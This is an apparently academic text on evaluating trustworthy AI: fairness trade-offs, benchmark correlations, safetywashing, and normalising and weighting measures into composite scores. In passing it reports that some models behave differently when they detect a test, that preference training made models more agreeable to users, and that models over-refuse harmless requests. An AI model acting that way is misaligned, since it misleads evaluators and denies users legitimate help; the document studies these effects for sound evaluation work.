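If precision and miss rates are equal across the groups, the false-positive rates must differ unless the base rates are equal or the predictor is perfect and has no false positives. The ratio of the false-positive rates then equals the ratio of p/(1 − p) in the two groups, which is 4 here. In Chouldechova's data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so the ratio would have been about 1.6.

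Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, extend the problem to any finite checklist of fairness criteria. They prove that if two groups' data differ at all, a model can pass every test on the list and still violate another criterion, even with equal base rates. Passing more tests reduces the worst remaining violation if the tests are well chosen. The theorem is a good reason not to call a tool "certified fair", but it covers every statistical difference between groups, many of which would not harm anyone.

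One reply to Chouldechova's result is that exact equality is unnecessary. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) allowed precision, miss rates and false-positive rates to differ by up to 5 points between groups. They found many combinations that met all three limits when base rates differed by less than 20 points. The base rates in the example above differ by 30 points, but better performance also makes the limits easier to meet. If precision rose to 0.95 in both groups, the false-positive rates would be 4.2% and 1.1%, a difference within the 5-point limit. Group A's rate would still be four times Group B's, however, so this reply works much better when groups are compared by differences than by ratios.

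Bell and colleagues also searched five real datasets for selections of people that met the limits. For one Ukrainian school exam, where the base rates of rural and urban pupils differed by 18 percentage points, they found none. The searches used the true outcomes, so a model that has to predict those outcomes may not find a suitable selection even where one exists.

A second reply is to choose the measure according to the harm at stake. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) matches fairness measures to harms, and *Algorithmic Fairness in Business Analytics* (2022) likewise advises focusing on the benefits or burdens that matter in context. Missed disease is the main harm for the X-ray tool, so the hospital should compare miss rates. If a high-risk rating brings a longer sentence, the main harm falls on people who would not have reoffended, which favours comparing false-positive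 rates. Chouldechova notes that some risk scores direct people to support instead of punishment. In those cases, the people the score misses may lose most.

People may still disagree about which harm matters. *I think this is fair* (2025) studied how stakeholders assess fairness in credit decisions. Participants most often chose counterfactual fairness (31 times), which requires that a person get the same result if a feature such as sex were different. They chose equal true-positive rates 20 times. Only six participants made the same choice for every feature they considered.

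Choosing by harm is the better reply because it applies however much the base rates differ and gives a reason to accept one gap over another. The hospital should still report the gaps it accepts, so that the people they disadvantage can object.

### Tests, human judgement and process checks

Evidence for a measure can come from tests of the system, people's judgements, or checks on how an organisation built and runs it. *Ethical AI Governance* (McCormack and Bendechache, 2024) drew on 34 papers about evaluating trustworthy AI and found that the most common methods were conceptual, meaning that they were presented without implementation details or without testing.

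Tests are the best evidence of what a system does under stated conditions. They are weaker evidence of what it does under other conditions, and some models behave differently when they detect a test. Automated tests are consistent and easy to repeat, but McCormack and Bendechache point out that automated methods need predefined metrics, which many aspects of trustworthiness lack.

People can judge qualities that are hard to test, such as whether an explanation is useful. But users may be wrong, so it helps to observe what they do as well. The hospital could give radiologists some images on which the tool is wrong and count how often they follow its advice with and without explanations. If the explanations make no difference, the radiologists' approval of them is better evidence that they trust the tool than that the tool is trustworthy.

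Process checks can cover events that have not happened yet, for example by checking whether staff know how to switch off a failing tool. They usually rely on questionnaires and documents. McCormack and Bendechache report that these take a lot of time, and that organisations often know too little about outside data to answer fully. A tool can also be bad even if its documents are complete. The hospital should therefore prefer tests for error rates and use process checks mainly where testing is impossible or would come too late.

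### Which attributes lack measures

Another review by McCormack and Bendechache, *A Comprehensive Survey and Classification of Evaluation Criteria for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2024), covers 63 publications and follows the EU expert group's seven requirements. They found many metrics for fairness, some for robustness and safety, and a handful for privacy and transparency. They found none for accountability, human oversight, or societal and environmental well-being.

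The largest survey gives a different picture of transparency. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What Matters*, collected 791 measures from 257 articles, most of them published between 2017 and August 2023. Fairness accounted for 46% of the measures, transparency for 21%, privacy for 14% and trust for 11%. The remaining seven principles, including responsibility and sustainability, shared about 10%. (Some measures counted under more than one principle.)

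The two surveys disagree partly because they count different things. McCormack and Bendechache mostly reserve "metric" for numbers calculated from interactions with a system. Rismani and colleagues also include users' own reports of how well they understand a system, and estimates of its energy use. Transparency therefore has many measures of explanations and understanding but few of disclosure. McCormack and Bendechache found none designed for the transparency of outcomes, which includes whether people can challenge a decision. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a list of 100 indicators of what developers disclose, is a partial remedy.

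The shortage is not due to a lack of interest. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (2025) reviewed 43 papers from two AI ethics conferences and found that 21 mentioned transparency and 12 mentioned accountability, while only 4 mentioned robustness.

Accountability remains the clearest gap. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) reports a notable scarcity of accountability methods and benchmarks for agents, and proposes three preliminary metrics. One of them, the interruption success rate, quantifies whether people can stop an agent. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for applications built on language models, lists four criteria that no existing instrument measures:

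- whether every part of the accountability system is working
- whether someone can reconstruct a decision from start to finish
- whether human review meaningfully alters outputs
- whether incidents lead to recorded changes.

Human review, for example, is hard to measure. If radiologists overrule the X-ray tool in only 1% of cases, they may be approving its answers without checking them, or the tool may be very good. The hospital could find out which by planting known errors among the tool's answers and counting how many the radiologists catch.

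Assessors often lack guidance on what counts as a good value for a measure. Only 27% of the measures that Rismani and colleagues collected came with an explicit criterion, and *Unifying VXAI* (2025), which reviewed 41 metrics for explanations, found that few had clear thresholds. Rismani and colleagues also found no case in which researchers had traced a measurement of one component, such as a model or dataset, to harm that users experienced. A measure that is easy to calculate may therefore not capture what its name suggests.

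### Recording a measure so that others can repeat it

Awadid and colleagues distinguish repeatability, or how much results vary between runs under the same conditions, from reproducibility, or whether someone can reproduce the whole experiment. Reproducing it requires a full record, including the reason for choosing the measure. McCormack and Bendechache found that researchers often gave no such reason. The EU's AI Act requires providers of certain high-risk systems to document why their performance metrics are appropriate. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) argues that providers should declare and justify these choices in a standard format, so that oversight bodies can compare them across providers and over time.

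The fields in Rismani and colleagues' dataset, which include the measurement process, the criterion and the related harm, are a useful starting point. Someone repeating the work also needs details of the system and the data. The hospital's record for one measure might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Attribute and harm | Fairness; later treatment for women whose disease the tool misses |
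| Measure | True-positive rate for men minus that for women, in percentage points; best value 0 |
| Reason for the choice | Missed disease is the most serious harm in this use |
| System | Software version and the score above which the tool flags an image |
| Data | 1,000 suspicious images from men and 1,000 from women, drawn at random from the hospital's fixed scanners |
| Source of the correct answers | Two radiologists, with a third to settle disagreements |
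| Criterion, set before the test | No more than 2 points in either direction |
| Result | 4 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.1 to 5.9 |

For a language model, the record should also include the exact prompts, the number of attempts, the settings that control randomness, and the person or program that judged the answers. A second team can then try to repeat the measurement from the record alone. If the second team's result is far outside the first team's confidence interval, the record probably omits something important, such as how the radiologists decided which images were suspicious.

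## How the measures affect one another

People often confuse two relations between measures. Two measures are correlated across systems when systems that do well on one tend to do well on the other. They trade off within a system when changing it to improve one measure makes the other worse. Both can be true of the same two measures. Among the X-ray tools on the market, those that miss the fewest cases may also raise the fewest false alarms, because their suppliers have more data and better engineers. But if a hospital sets one of these tools to flag more images, the tool will miss fewer cases and raise more false alarms.

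*Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) gives an example of two image classifiers trained on a mix of normal images and images altered to cause mistakes. The experiment varied how much weight the normal images had in training.

| Network | Weight on normal images | Accuracy on normal images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | Lower | 92.1% | 43.5% |
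| Smaller | Higher | 92.8% | 44.9% |
| Larger | Lower | 94.2% | 48.3% |
| Larger | Higher | 94.6% | 46.6% |

The larger network was more accurate than the smaller one at both settings, on normal images and under attack. Putting more weight on normal images raised the larger network's normal accuracy by 0.4 points but lowered its accuracy under attack by 1.6 points. The same change improved the smaller network on both measures, so the trade-off was not inevitable, although chance may explain differences this small.

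A system's results depend on its resources, such as its size and training data, and on how its developers use them. More resources can improve two measures at once, which makes the measures correlate across systems. When resources are fixed, improving one measure may worsen the other. A buyer choosing between finished products mainly needs to know about correlations, which indicate how much new information a second measure adds. An engineer, or a buyer who asks a supplier to change a product, needs to know about trade-offs.

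Some trade-offs follow from arithmetic alone, such as the conflict between fairness measures that Chouldechova proved. Most others depend on the data and the method, so only experiments can show how large they are.

### Robustness and accuracy

In the best-known case for a trade-off, *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues showed that for some kinds of data, robustness to deliberate attack inherently conflicts with accuracy on normal inputs. Suppose a classifier can use one strong feature that indicates the right answer 95% of the time and that an attacker cannot change. It can also use hundreds of faint features that together give the right answer 99% of the time, but an attacker can reverse them with tiny changes. A classifier that relies on the faint features is right 99% of the time on normal inputs and 1% of the time under attack. One that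 ignores them is right 95% of the time in both cases. More training data would not remove this conflict, because the faint features do improve accuracy when nobody is attacking.

Later researchers questioned how far this applies to real images. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) reports Stutz and colleagues' argument that it depends on whether the altered images still resemble natural ones. The paper also presents a training method that improves both measures. According to *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026), training on extra unlabelled images also reduces the trade-off.

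In practice, making an image classifier robust still tends to reduce its accuracy on normal images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust classifiers with ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the robust models in the largest group were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate on normal images than ordinary models with the same or a similar design. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the difference was 8.5 points. Many of the CIFAR-10 comparisons were between models with only similar designs, but the difference was almost the same, 7.9 points, when the designs matched exactly. Only two robust models were more accurate than their ordinary counterparts, each by 0.4 points.

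Among the robust models, by contrast, greater robustness went with higher accuracy on normal images. The ten most robust models in the largest CIFAR-10 group averaged 93.7% accuracy on these images, while the whole group of 98 averaged 87.5%. A buyer who looked only at these models might conclude that robustness does not reduce accuracy.

The direction of a correlation also depends on which systems are in the sample. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (Su et al., 2018) studied 18 ImageNet classifiers and found that the more accurate ones were easier to fool. An assessor should therefore calculate correlations from systems similar to the ones being compared.

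### Privacy and unequal accuracy

In 2019, Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that differential privacy can reduce accuracy more for some groups than for others. In the training method they studied, the developer limits how much any one record can change the model at each step, then adds random noise. A model usually has to change more to learn from unusual records, so the limit affects these most. The noise also hides more of what the model could learn from a small group, because the group contributes fewer records. Their model for classifying faces by gender was less accurate on Black faces than on white faces, and differential privacy widened the gap.

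Training for robustness can also widen gaps in a model's performance between groups. *A.I. Robustness* (2022), a survey, describes experiments in which training on attacks produced large differences in both accuracy and robustness between groups of data. In a hospital, improving a model's privacy or security could therefore worsen its results for patients who are rare in the training data, while the average miss rate might barely change.

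Privacy protection may have side effects beyond accuracy. *One Risk Down, Another Up* (Meng, Cong and colleagues, 2025) reports that a language model trained with differential privacy at an epsilon of 8 complied with harmful requests 17% more often than the same model without this protection. This result comes from only one model, whose accuracy was not compared between groups, so it neither confirms nor contradicts the earlier finding.

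### Preference training and other safety methods

Developers often train language models on people's preferences between pairs of answers. They first train the model to imitate the preferred answers, then adjust it to make preferred answers more likely than rejected ones. Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, trained four models of up to 7 billion parameters this way, using about 100,000 comparisons of general helpfulness and harmlessness. They used two versions of the second step and measured five attributes before and after training.

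| Attribute | Measure | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics | Share of immoral actions that the model failed to call immoral | Fell from 57% to 38% or 40%, depending on the version |
| Stereotypes | Share of stereotyped statements that the model agreed with | Rose by 150% |
| Truthfulness | Accuracy on 817 questions about common misconceptions | Fell by 25% |
| Privacy | Disclosure of details that a user had asked the model to keep private | Rose by 12% |
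| Toxicity | Highest toxicity among five continuations of a text | No clear change |

Li and colleagues suggest that the training made the models more inclined to agree with users, which may also explain the improvement in ethics. In the ethics test, the models had to say whether actions were immoral. Every action was, so the right answer was always yes, whereas yes was always wrong in the stereotype test. A model that had only become more likely to say yes would improve on the first test and get worse on the second, even if its grasp of ethics hadn't changed. Including moral actions in the ethics test would have distinguished this effect from a real improvement in ethics.

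Later experiments found that reducing one risk sometimes reduced others and sometimes increased them. Meng and colleagues examined 32 models that developers had modified to reduce one risk, and measured the effects on other risks. In 166 comparisons, another risk rose significantly 83 times and fell significantly 45 times. The significance tests accounted for random variation in a model's answers, but not for variation between training runs.

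In controlled tests on three models, a method's effects on other risks depended on its purpose. Methods for improving safety reduced other risks 17 times and increased them 9 times, while methods for improving fairness reduced them 8 times and increased them 22 times. Additional training alone does not seem to cause these side effects. One privacy method made a model comply with harmful requests 35% more often, whereas a similar amount of training on mathematics problems reduced compliance by 6%.

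Direct preference optimisation, one of the safety methods, was also one of the two versions that Li and colleagues used. When the training was aimed at safety, it reduced agreement with stereotypes in all three models, by between 20% and 61%. Li and colleagues found the opposite with general preference data. The starting models also differed, but the training data probably explain at least part of the contrast. A supplier's statement that it used preference training therefore does little to help predict a model's other scores.

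A change unrelated to safety can affect several attributes. In *Benchmarking Trustworthiness of SLMs* (2026), one method of shrinking a language model by removing some of its connections lowered its privacy score from 60% to 53% and its robustness score from 69% to 64%, but raised its fairness score from 45% to 55%. Another method lowered the fairness score to 24%. The hospital should therefore repeat all its tests after an update, including those for attributes that the supplier did not mean to change.

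Whether an assessor finds a side effect can also depend on the test used. One of Meng and colleagues' models was no more likely than before to answer direct requests for private information, but it leaked 60% more email addresses when the team tried to extract them. *A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) reports that researchers who propose safety methods rarely analyse side effects such as the refusal of harmless requests.

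### Safety scores and general capability

More capable models often score higher on safety tests. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) studied this with 26 chat models. They rescaled the models' scores on tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics so that each test had the same mean and spread. They then calculated the weighted sum of these scores that varied most between models, known as the first principal component. This sum captured 71% of the variation, so they used it as each model's capability score and calculated its rank correlation with the scores on each safety test. A correlation of 1 means that both scores rank the models in the same order, and −1 means the reverse order.

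| Safety test (a higher score is safer) | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Recognising immoral actions | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| Avoiding stereotypes when a question lacks the information to answer it | −0.37 |
| Resisting three kinds of attack designed to elicit harmful answers | −0.28 to −0.43 |
| Not repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons or cyberattacks | −0.81 to −0.88 |

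About half of the safety tests were closely related to capability. Ren and colleagues use the term "safetywashing" for presenting general capability improvements as safety progress. A developer could do this by training a larger model and reporting only the tests in the first two rows.

The choice of measure can create such a correlation. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, is the average squared difference between a model's confidence and the result, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. For a model that is always equally confident, it equals:

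(accuracy − confidence)² + accuracy × (1 − accuracy)

Only the first term concerns calibration. A model that is right 60% of the time and always 60% confident is perfectly calibrated, but its Brier score is 0.24, where lower is better. A model that is right 95% of the time and always 99% confident is slightly overconfident, yet its score is much better, at 0.049. Across the language models, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while a measure that isolates calibration error had a correlation of only 0.20.

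A measure's correlation with capability matters less to a buyer than to a research funder. The funder wants to know whether a safety method achieved anything that a larger model would not have achieved anyway. A hospital that needs accurate answers benefits from them whatever their cause, but it should not treat high scores on tests of knowledge, reasoning and misconceptions as three independent reasons to choose a model.

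Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, revisited the question with 53 models and 56 tests, keeping 48 of the tests for the main analysis. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more closely related to capability tests than to other tests of the same attribute, although for privacy and unsafe behaviour the relation to capability was negative. In one widely used bias test, for example, models are told that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asked who is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons poorly. Accuracy on this test was more closely related to reasoning than to other measures of bias.

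### How many properties safety tests measure

Factor analysis is a statistical method for finding a few underlying properties that could explain the correlations between many measures. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) applied it to the scores of 134 language models on eight safety tests. One factor explained 47% of the variation between models, while three explained 77%. The researchers called the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm.

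Scores on two tests of refusing harmful requests had a correlation of 0.89, so the second test added little information about how models ranked. Both had correlations of about −0.7 with a test of whether models answer harmless requests that look harmful. Truthfulness was almost unrelated to refusal strictness. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues caution that the data do not clearly settle whether there are two factors or three, and that the factor names are only summaries. Since they included no capability tests, the truthfulness factor may partly reflect capability, as the results of Ren and colleagues suggest.

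*aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) found a weaker conflict among 121 models. Models that scored higher on answering harmless requests tended to score lower on resisting attacks (correlation −0.39) and on refusing harmful requests (−0.22). Privacy was nearly independent of most other attributes. Some attributes were positively correlated, including avoiding false statements and writing secure code (0.73).

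Two tests can also correlate because they are scored in similar ways. Desai and colleagues could predict the correlation between two tests better from whether both used a language model as the judge than from whether both concerned the same attribute. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) separated the effects of questions and scoring by pairing each of five safety tests' questions with each test's scoring method and applying every combination to 13 models. The scoring methods caused more variation than the questions. The tests ranked models similarly for fraud and adult content, but not for privacy, political campaigning or hate. Before concluding that two tests measure the same property, an assessor should therefore score them in different ways and check that they still agree.

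### What correlation does to a combined score

Suppose an assessor gives three measures, A, B and C, equal weights:

score = (A + B + C) / 3

Suppose an assessor scores a system by averaging three measures, A, B and C, intending to give each one third of the weight. If A and B are almost perfectly correlated and on the same scale, they are both close to some shared quantity, S. The score is then about (2S + C) / 3, which gives S two thirds of the weight.

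The effect on rankings is larger still. Suppose all three measures vary equally between systems and C is unrelated to the others. If A and B were also unrelated to each other, C would account for a third of the variance in the score. When A and B are the same, the variance due to S is proportional to 2², or 4, and the variance due to C to 1², or 1, so C accounts for only a fifth.

Negative correlations have the opposite effect. Suppose a test of refusing harmful requests has a correlation of −0.7 with a test of answering harmless ones, and a test of truthfulness is unrelated to both. When the three are added together, the first two largely cancel out, so models that refuse too much and models that refuse too little can get similar totals. Truthfulness accounts for 63% of the variance in the total, even though it has a third of the weight.

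An assessor who gives equal weights to two similar tests of refusing harmful requests and one test of answering harmless requests might get these results:

| | First refusal test | Second refusal test | Harmless requests answered | Equal weights | Refusal tests averaged first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.60 | 0.827 | 0.770 |
| Model Y | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.823 | 0.830 |

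When each measure has equal weight, Model X scores higher overall because its advantage in refusing harmful requests counts twice. If the assessor first averages the refusal tests and then weights the two kinds of behaviour equally, Model Y scores clearly higher.

### Merging, reweighting or reporting separately

Merging suits measures that concern the same harm and would give similar results for any plausible system. The assessor can average them, as in the last column above, or keep the more reliable one. Averaging reduces random error, and it works even if one group contains many more tests than another. Deniz and colleagues, for example, average the tests within each of nine areas before averaging the areas.

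Reweighting keeps both measures in the score but reduces their combined weight. It suits measures that partly overlap, such as error rates on all patients and on patients over 80. The Choquet integral can make a similar adjustment through terms for pairs of attributes. The assessor should not derive the weights from correlations alone, because these change when new systems enter the sample. The method that Ren and colleagues use for capability would give overlapping measures more weight, not less, because the first principal component tends to favor measures that rise and fall together.

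It is best to report measures separately when improving one often worsens another. Readers can then see, for example, that one model refuses more harmful requests than another but answers fewer harmless ones, and decide which difference matters more. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues recommend separate reporting for distinct abilities, and advise evaluators to justify the weights in any total score.

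Two correlated measures may protect people from different harms, which is a reason to keep both. Suppose X-ray tools that are good at finding tumours are usually good at finding collapsed lungs too, with a correlation of 0.9. If a hospital tested only for tumours, it could still buy one of the few tools that find tumours well but often miss collapsed lungs. Suppliers would also have less reason to keep their tools good at finding collapsed lungs, so the correlation might not last. Counting both benefits is not double counting, because a tool that finds both conditions helps two sets of patients.

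A measure's low correlation with the others is no reason to remove it. Desai and colleagues give the example of the Apgar score for newborn babies, which combines five signs that need not be correlated. Each sign, such as pulse or breathing, can reveal a problem that the others miss.

The decision therefore depends on what each measure is for as well as on the statistics. The hospital could ask whether a tool might pass one test and fail the other, and whether that failure could cause harm that the remaining test would not detect. If so, it should keep both measures and weight each according to the harm it helps detect.

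A failure on one measure can go unnoticed even when that measure counts towards the overall score. Deniz and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a privacy score of 91.1 and its successor, GPT-5, a score of 69.4. Privacy was one of nine equally weighted areas, so this fall took only 2.4 points off the overall score, which still rose from 78.0 to 81.8 because of gains in other areas.

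## Putting the measures on one scale

After choosing which measures to keep, an assessor has to put their values on one scale, usually from 0 to 1, before combining them. This step is called normalisation. Suppose a lender is choosing between three systems that recommend approving or rejecting loan applications, and has tested all three on the same applications.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
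| Accuracy | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Gap in true-positive rates between two groups | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Accuracy on corrupted inputs | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.67 |

The true-positive rate here is the share of creditworthy applicants whom the system approves. Corrupted inputs are applications with errors such as a mistyped income. System C is best on the first two measures and worst on the third, so the lender can't choose without weighing one measure against another.

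Someone who flips a coin gets half of all yes-or-no decisions right, so the lender scales both accuracies from 0.5, which scores 0, to 1, which scores 1. System A's accuracy of 0.92 becomes (0.92 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.84. For the gap, where lower is better, the obvious score is one minus the gap. The lender could also decide that a gap of 0.20 is bad enough to score 0. The two choices give opposite rankings:

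| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, scaled | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Accuracy on corrupted inputs, scaled | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.34 |
| Gap, scored as one minus the gap | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| **Equal-weight mean** | **0.780** | **0.760** | **0.747** |
| Gap, if 0.20 scores 0 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| **Equal-weight mean** | **0.647** | **0.707** | **0.720** |

The seemingly neutral score of one minus the gap reaches 0 only when the gap is 1, which would mean approving every creditworthy applicant in one group and none in the other. Because this endpoint is so extreme, all three systems score at least 0.90 and the gap hardly affects the result.

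Changing the endpoint alters the rate at which the lender trades one measure for another, even though the weights stay equal. One percentage point of accuracy adds 0.02 to the scaled accuracy under both methods. Narrowing the gap by one point adds 0.01 to the gap's score under the first method and 0.05 under the second. A one-point reduction in the gap is worth half a point of accuracy in the first case and two and a half points in the second.

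### Scales taken from the systems being compared

The lender might hope to avoid choosing endpoints by letting the test results determine the scale. There are three common ways to do this:

- **Min-max:** (value − worst value) / (best value − worst value), so that the worst system on each measure scores 0 and the best scores 1.
- **Z-score:** (value − mean) / standard deviation, with the sign reversed where lower values are better.
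- **Rank:** the system's position on each measure, with 1 for the best.

The table gives the average over the three measures, first for all three systems and then for A and B alone.

| Method | A | B | C | A, without C | B, without C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Min-max | 0.444 | 0.481 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.333 |
| Z-score | −0.20 | −0.12 | 0.32 | 0.33 | −0.33 |
| Rank (lower is better) | 2.00 | 2.33 | 1.67 | 1.33 | 1.67 |

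With min-max, B ranks above A when C is in the comparison, but A ranks above B when C is removed, even though neither A nor B has changed. This is called rank reversal. C has poor accuracy on corrupted inputs, so B's 0.76 on that measure scores 0.69 when C is included. Without C, B is the worse of the two on that measure and scores 0. C's high accuracy also holds A's accuracy score down to 0.33, and removing C raises it to 1. Z-scores reverse the order of A and B for similar reasons.

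Ranks keep A ahead of B here, but they can also reverse the order. Suppose two more suppliers enter systems that have gaps of 0.06 and 0.08 and are worse than A, B and C on both kinds of accuracy. Both gaps fall between B's and A's, so A drops from third to fifth on that measure and its average rank worsens to 2.67. B's average stays at 2.33, so B moves ahead. A supplier could exploit this by entering a product that it never expected to sell.

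If C's results change what the lender considers acceptable, the lender should change its endpoints openly and rescore every system. The results show that a gap of 0.02 is achievable, which might reasonably lower the lender's opinion of A. One could defend min-max on this ground, but its scores would stop reflecting this information if C's supplier withdrew, even though the lender would still know it.

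The same instability affects comparisons over time. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a guide to building indices such as country rankings, points out that new data can change the minimum or maximum, so compilers must recalculate the old scores. One very bad system can also squeeze all the others together near 1. The Environmental Sustainability Index limits the effect of such extremes by resetting any value beyond the 2.5th or 97.5th percentile to that percentile.

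Min-max and z-scores also exaggerate small differences. If three systems had accuracies of 0.950, 0.951 and 0.952, min-max would score them 0, 0.5 and 1, the same scores it would give to accuracies of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. Ranks can also hide large differences. In the OECD's data on average years of schooling, the United States ranks one place above Norway with 0.1 more years, and Hungary ranks one place above Austria with 0.7 more.

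Z-scores are still useful for statistical analysis of a fixed set of systems, such as Ren and colleagues' study of safety and capability. Ranks are still useful for ordinal grades and for scores whose absolute level can't be trusted. For example, *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) used AI judges, some stricter than others, to score the safety of language models. It measured how often a safe model outscored one whose refusals had been removed. This measure depends only on the order of the scores, so it stays the same if a judge lowers every score but keeps the order.

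Another method is to divide each value by the best one, but the result can depend on the unit. In an example from the OECD handbook, an index combines two countries' temperature and humidity. One country's score rises very slightly from one year to the next if the temperatures are in Celsius, but falls if they are in Fahrenheit. Chatbot ratings have the same problem because their zero is arbitrary. Ratios can mislead even when the scale has a true zero. For the X-ray tool, A's true-positive rate is 96% of C's, but A's miss rate is twice as high.

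The European Commission (2023) warns in its training slides on composite indicators that different normalisation methods may produce different rankings. Assessors should therefore choose the method before they see the results.

### Fixed anchors and who may set them

The alternative is to fix two anchors for each measure in advance:

score = (value − value that scores 0) / (value that scores 1 − value that scores 0)

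The formula also works when lower values are better. If the anchors for the gap are 0.20 and 0, B's gap of 0.04 scores (0.04 − 0.20) / (0 − 0.20), or 0.80. Assessors usually raise scores below 0 to 0 and lower scores above 1 to 1. Each system's score doesn't depend on the other systems' results, so A and B keep their averages of 0.647 and 0.707 whether or not C is for sale. A regulator can also compare scores from different years, as long as the anchors and the tests stay the same.

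Some anchors come from the mathematics of a measure. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) scores the agreement between an AI judge and people with a version of Cohen's kappa:

(observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Chance agreement scores 0 and perfect agreement scores 1. If a judge agrees with people 80% of the time when chance would give 50%, its score is 0.6. The lender's anchor of 0.5 for accuracy follows the same logic. The resulting score measures how much better than guessing a system is, but not whether the system is good enough. A real lender would probably reject even some systems with accuracy well above 0.5.

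Law can supply anchors in established industries. Piorkowski, Hind and Richards (2022) point out in *Quantitative AI Risk Assessments* that US law limits the energy a refrigerator of a given capacity may use each year. AI rules at the time included no such target values. New York City's law on AI in hiring, for instance, required an independent assessment of bias but set no threshold for passing it.

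Without a legal limit, someone else has to set the threshold. Mattioli and colleagues suggest that the expertise of AI and safety engineers may be enough to find suitable thresholds for loosely defined attributes. That is plausible for corrupted inputs, because engineers can find out which errors occur and what they lead to. It is much less convincing for the gap between groups, because knowing how to measure unequal treatment gives an engineer no special authority over how much of it applicants should have to accept. Suppliers have an obvious interest in lenient anchors, and the lender has some interest too.

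The right to set the anchor for unacceptable performance therefore belongs jointly to the people who would bear the harm, or their legitimate representatives, and whoever must answer for the decision. For the lender, this could mean consumer representatives and its compliance staff, working within any limits set by a regulator. Engineers should advise them on what is achievable. Everyone should agree on the anchors before seeing the results, since afterwards each party can work out which anchor favours its preferred system.

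They may not need to agree on an exact number. With equal weights and the accuracy anchors above, A comes first if the gap that scores 0 is more than 0.50, B comes first if it is between 0.33 and 0.50, and C comes first if it is between 0.10 and 0.33. A consumer group that proposes 0.15 and a lender that proposes 0.30 would disagree about the scores, but both would choose C.

### Eliciting a value function

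Fixed anchors set the ends of a scale but not its shape. The formula above is linear, so narrowing the gap from 0.20 to 0.15 counts as much as narrowing it from 0.05 to 0. Stakeholders may value these two improvements differently. A value function can reflect this because it maps each value of a measure to how satisfactory they find it, and it need not be linear.

Labreuche and Grabisch (2018), in *The Choquet integral for the aggregation of interval scales*, explain why assessors can't simply ask people to compare unlike measures. Few people could say whether they prefer a car's fuel consumption of 5 litres per 100 km to its top speed of 200 km/h, because the question hardly makes sense. Their solution matches only two levels across attributes, the one a person finds completely unacceptable and the one they find perfectly satisfactory. The person compares all other levels only with levels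 of the same attribute.

They build on a method called MACBETH, short for Measuring Attractiveness by a Categorical Based Evaluation Technique, which Mattioli and colleagues also recommend for AI. As Bana e Costa, de Corte and Vansnick (2004), in *On the mathematical foundations of MACBETH*, describe it, people need to make only qualitative judgements about differences in value. A panel could use it to score the gap in true-positive rates as follows:

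1. **Set the two reference levels.** The panel decides that a gap of 0.20 is unacceptable and that no gap is perfectly satisfactory.
2. **Add levels in between.** It chooses 0.05 and 0.10.
3. **Judge the differences.** For every pair of levels, the panel says how much better the smaller gap is, using six categories: very weak, weak, moderate, strong, very strong and extreme.
4. **Check for contradictions.** If moving from 0.10 to 0.05 is a strong improvement, moving from 0.10 all the way to 0 can't be a weak one. The panel has to revise judgements that no set of numbers could satisfy.
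5. **Calculate the numbers.** The categories count as 1 to 6. A computer finds the smallest scale on which each difference is at least as large as its category number, and on which differences in a higher category exceed those in a lower one by at least the difference between the category numbers.
6. **Rescale and review.** The assessor converts the results to a scale from 0 to 1, and the panel checks whether the distances between them seem right.

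Suppose the panel makes these judgements:

| Improvement to | From 0.05 | From 0.10 | From 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Weak | Very strong | Extreme |
| 0.05 | | Strong | Very strong |
| 0.10 | | | Weak |

The steps from 0.20 to 0.10, from 0.10 to 0.05 and from 0.05 to 0 must be at least 2, 4 and 2 units. These minimum values satisfy all the other conditions, so the levels are worth 0, 2, 6 and 8 units, or 0, 0.25, 0.75 and 1 after rescaling, and the panel never had to express its satisfaction as a number. With straight lines between these points, B and C still score 0.80 and 0.90, but A's score for its gap of 0.10 falls from 0.50 to 0.25, which lowers its average over the three measures from 0.647 to 0.563.

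Other numbers would fit the same judgements. If the middle step were 5 units, a gap of 0.10 would score 0.22. The review in the last step is important because the computer's scale is only one of many that the panel's words allow. The match between attributes is even less secure. MACBETH requires an unacceptable gap to be as unsatisfactory as an unacceptable accuracy. The lender's anchors probably fail this test, since an accuracy of 0.5 would make the system worthless while a gap of 0.20 might not.

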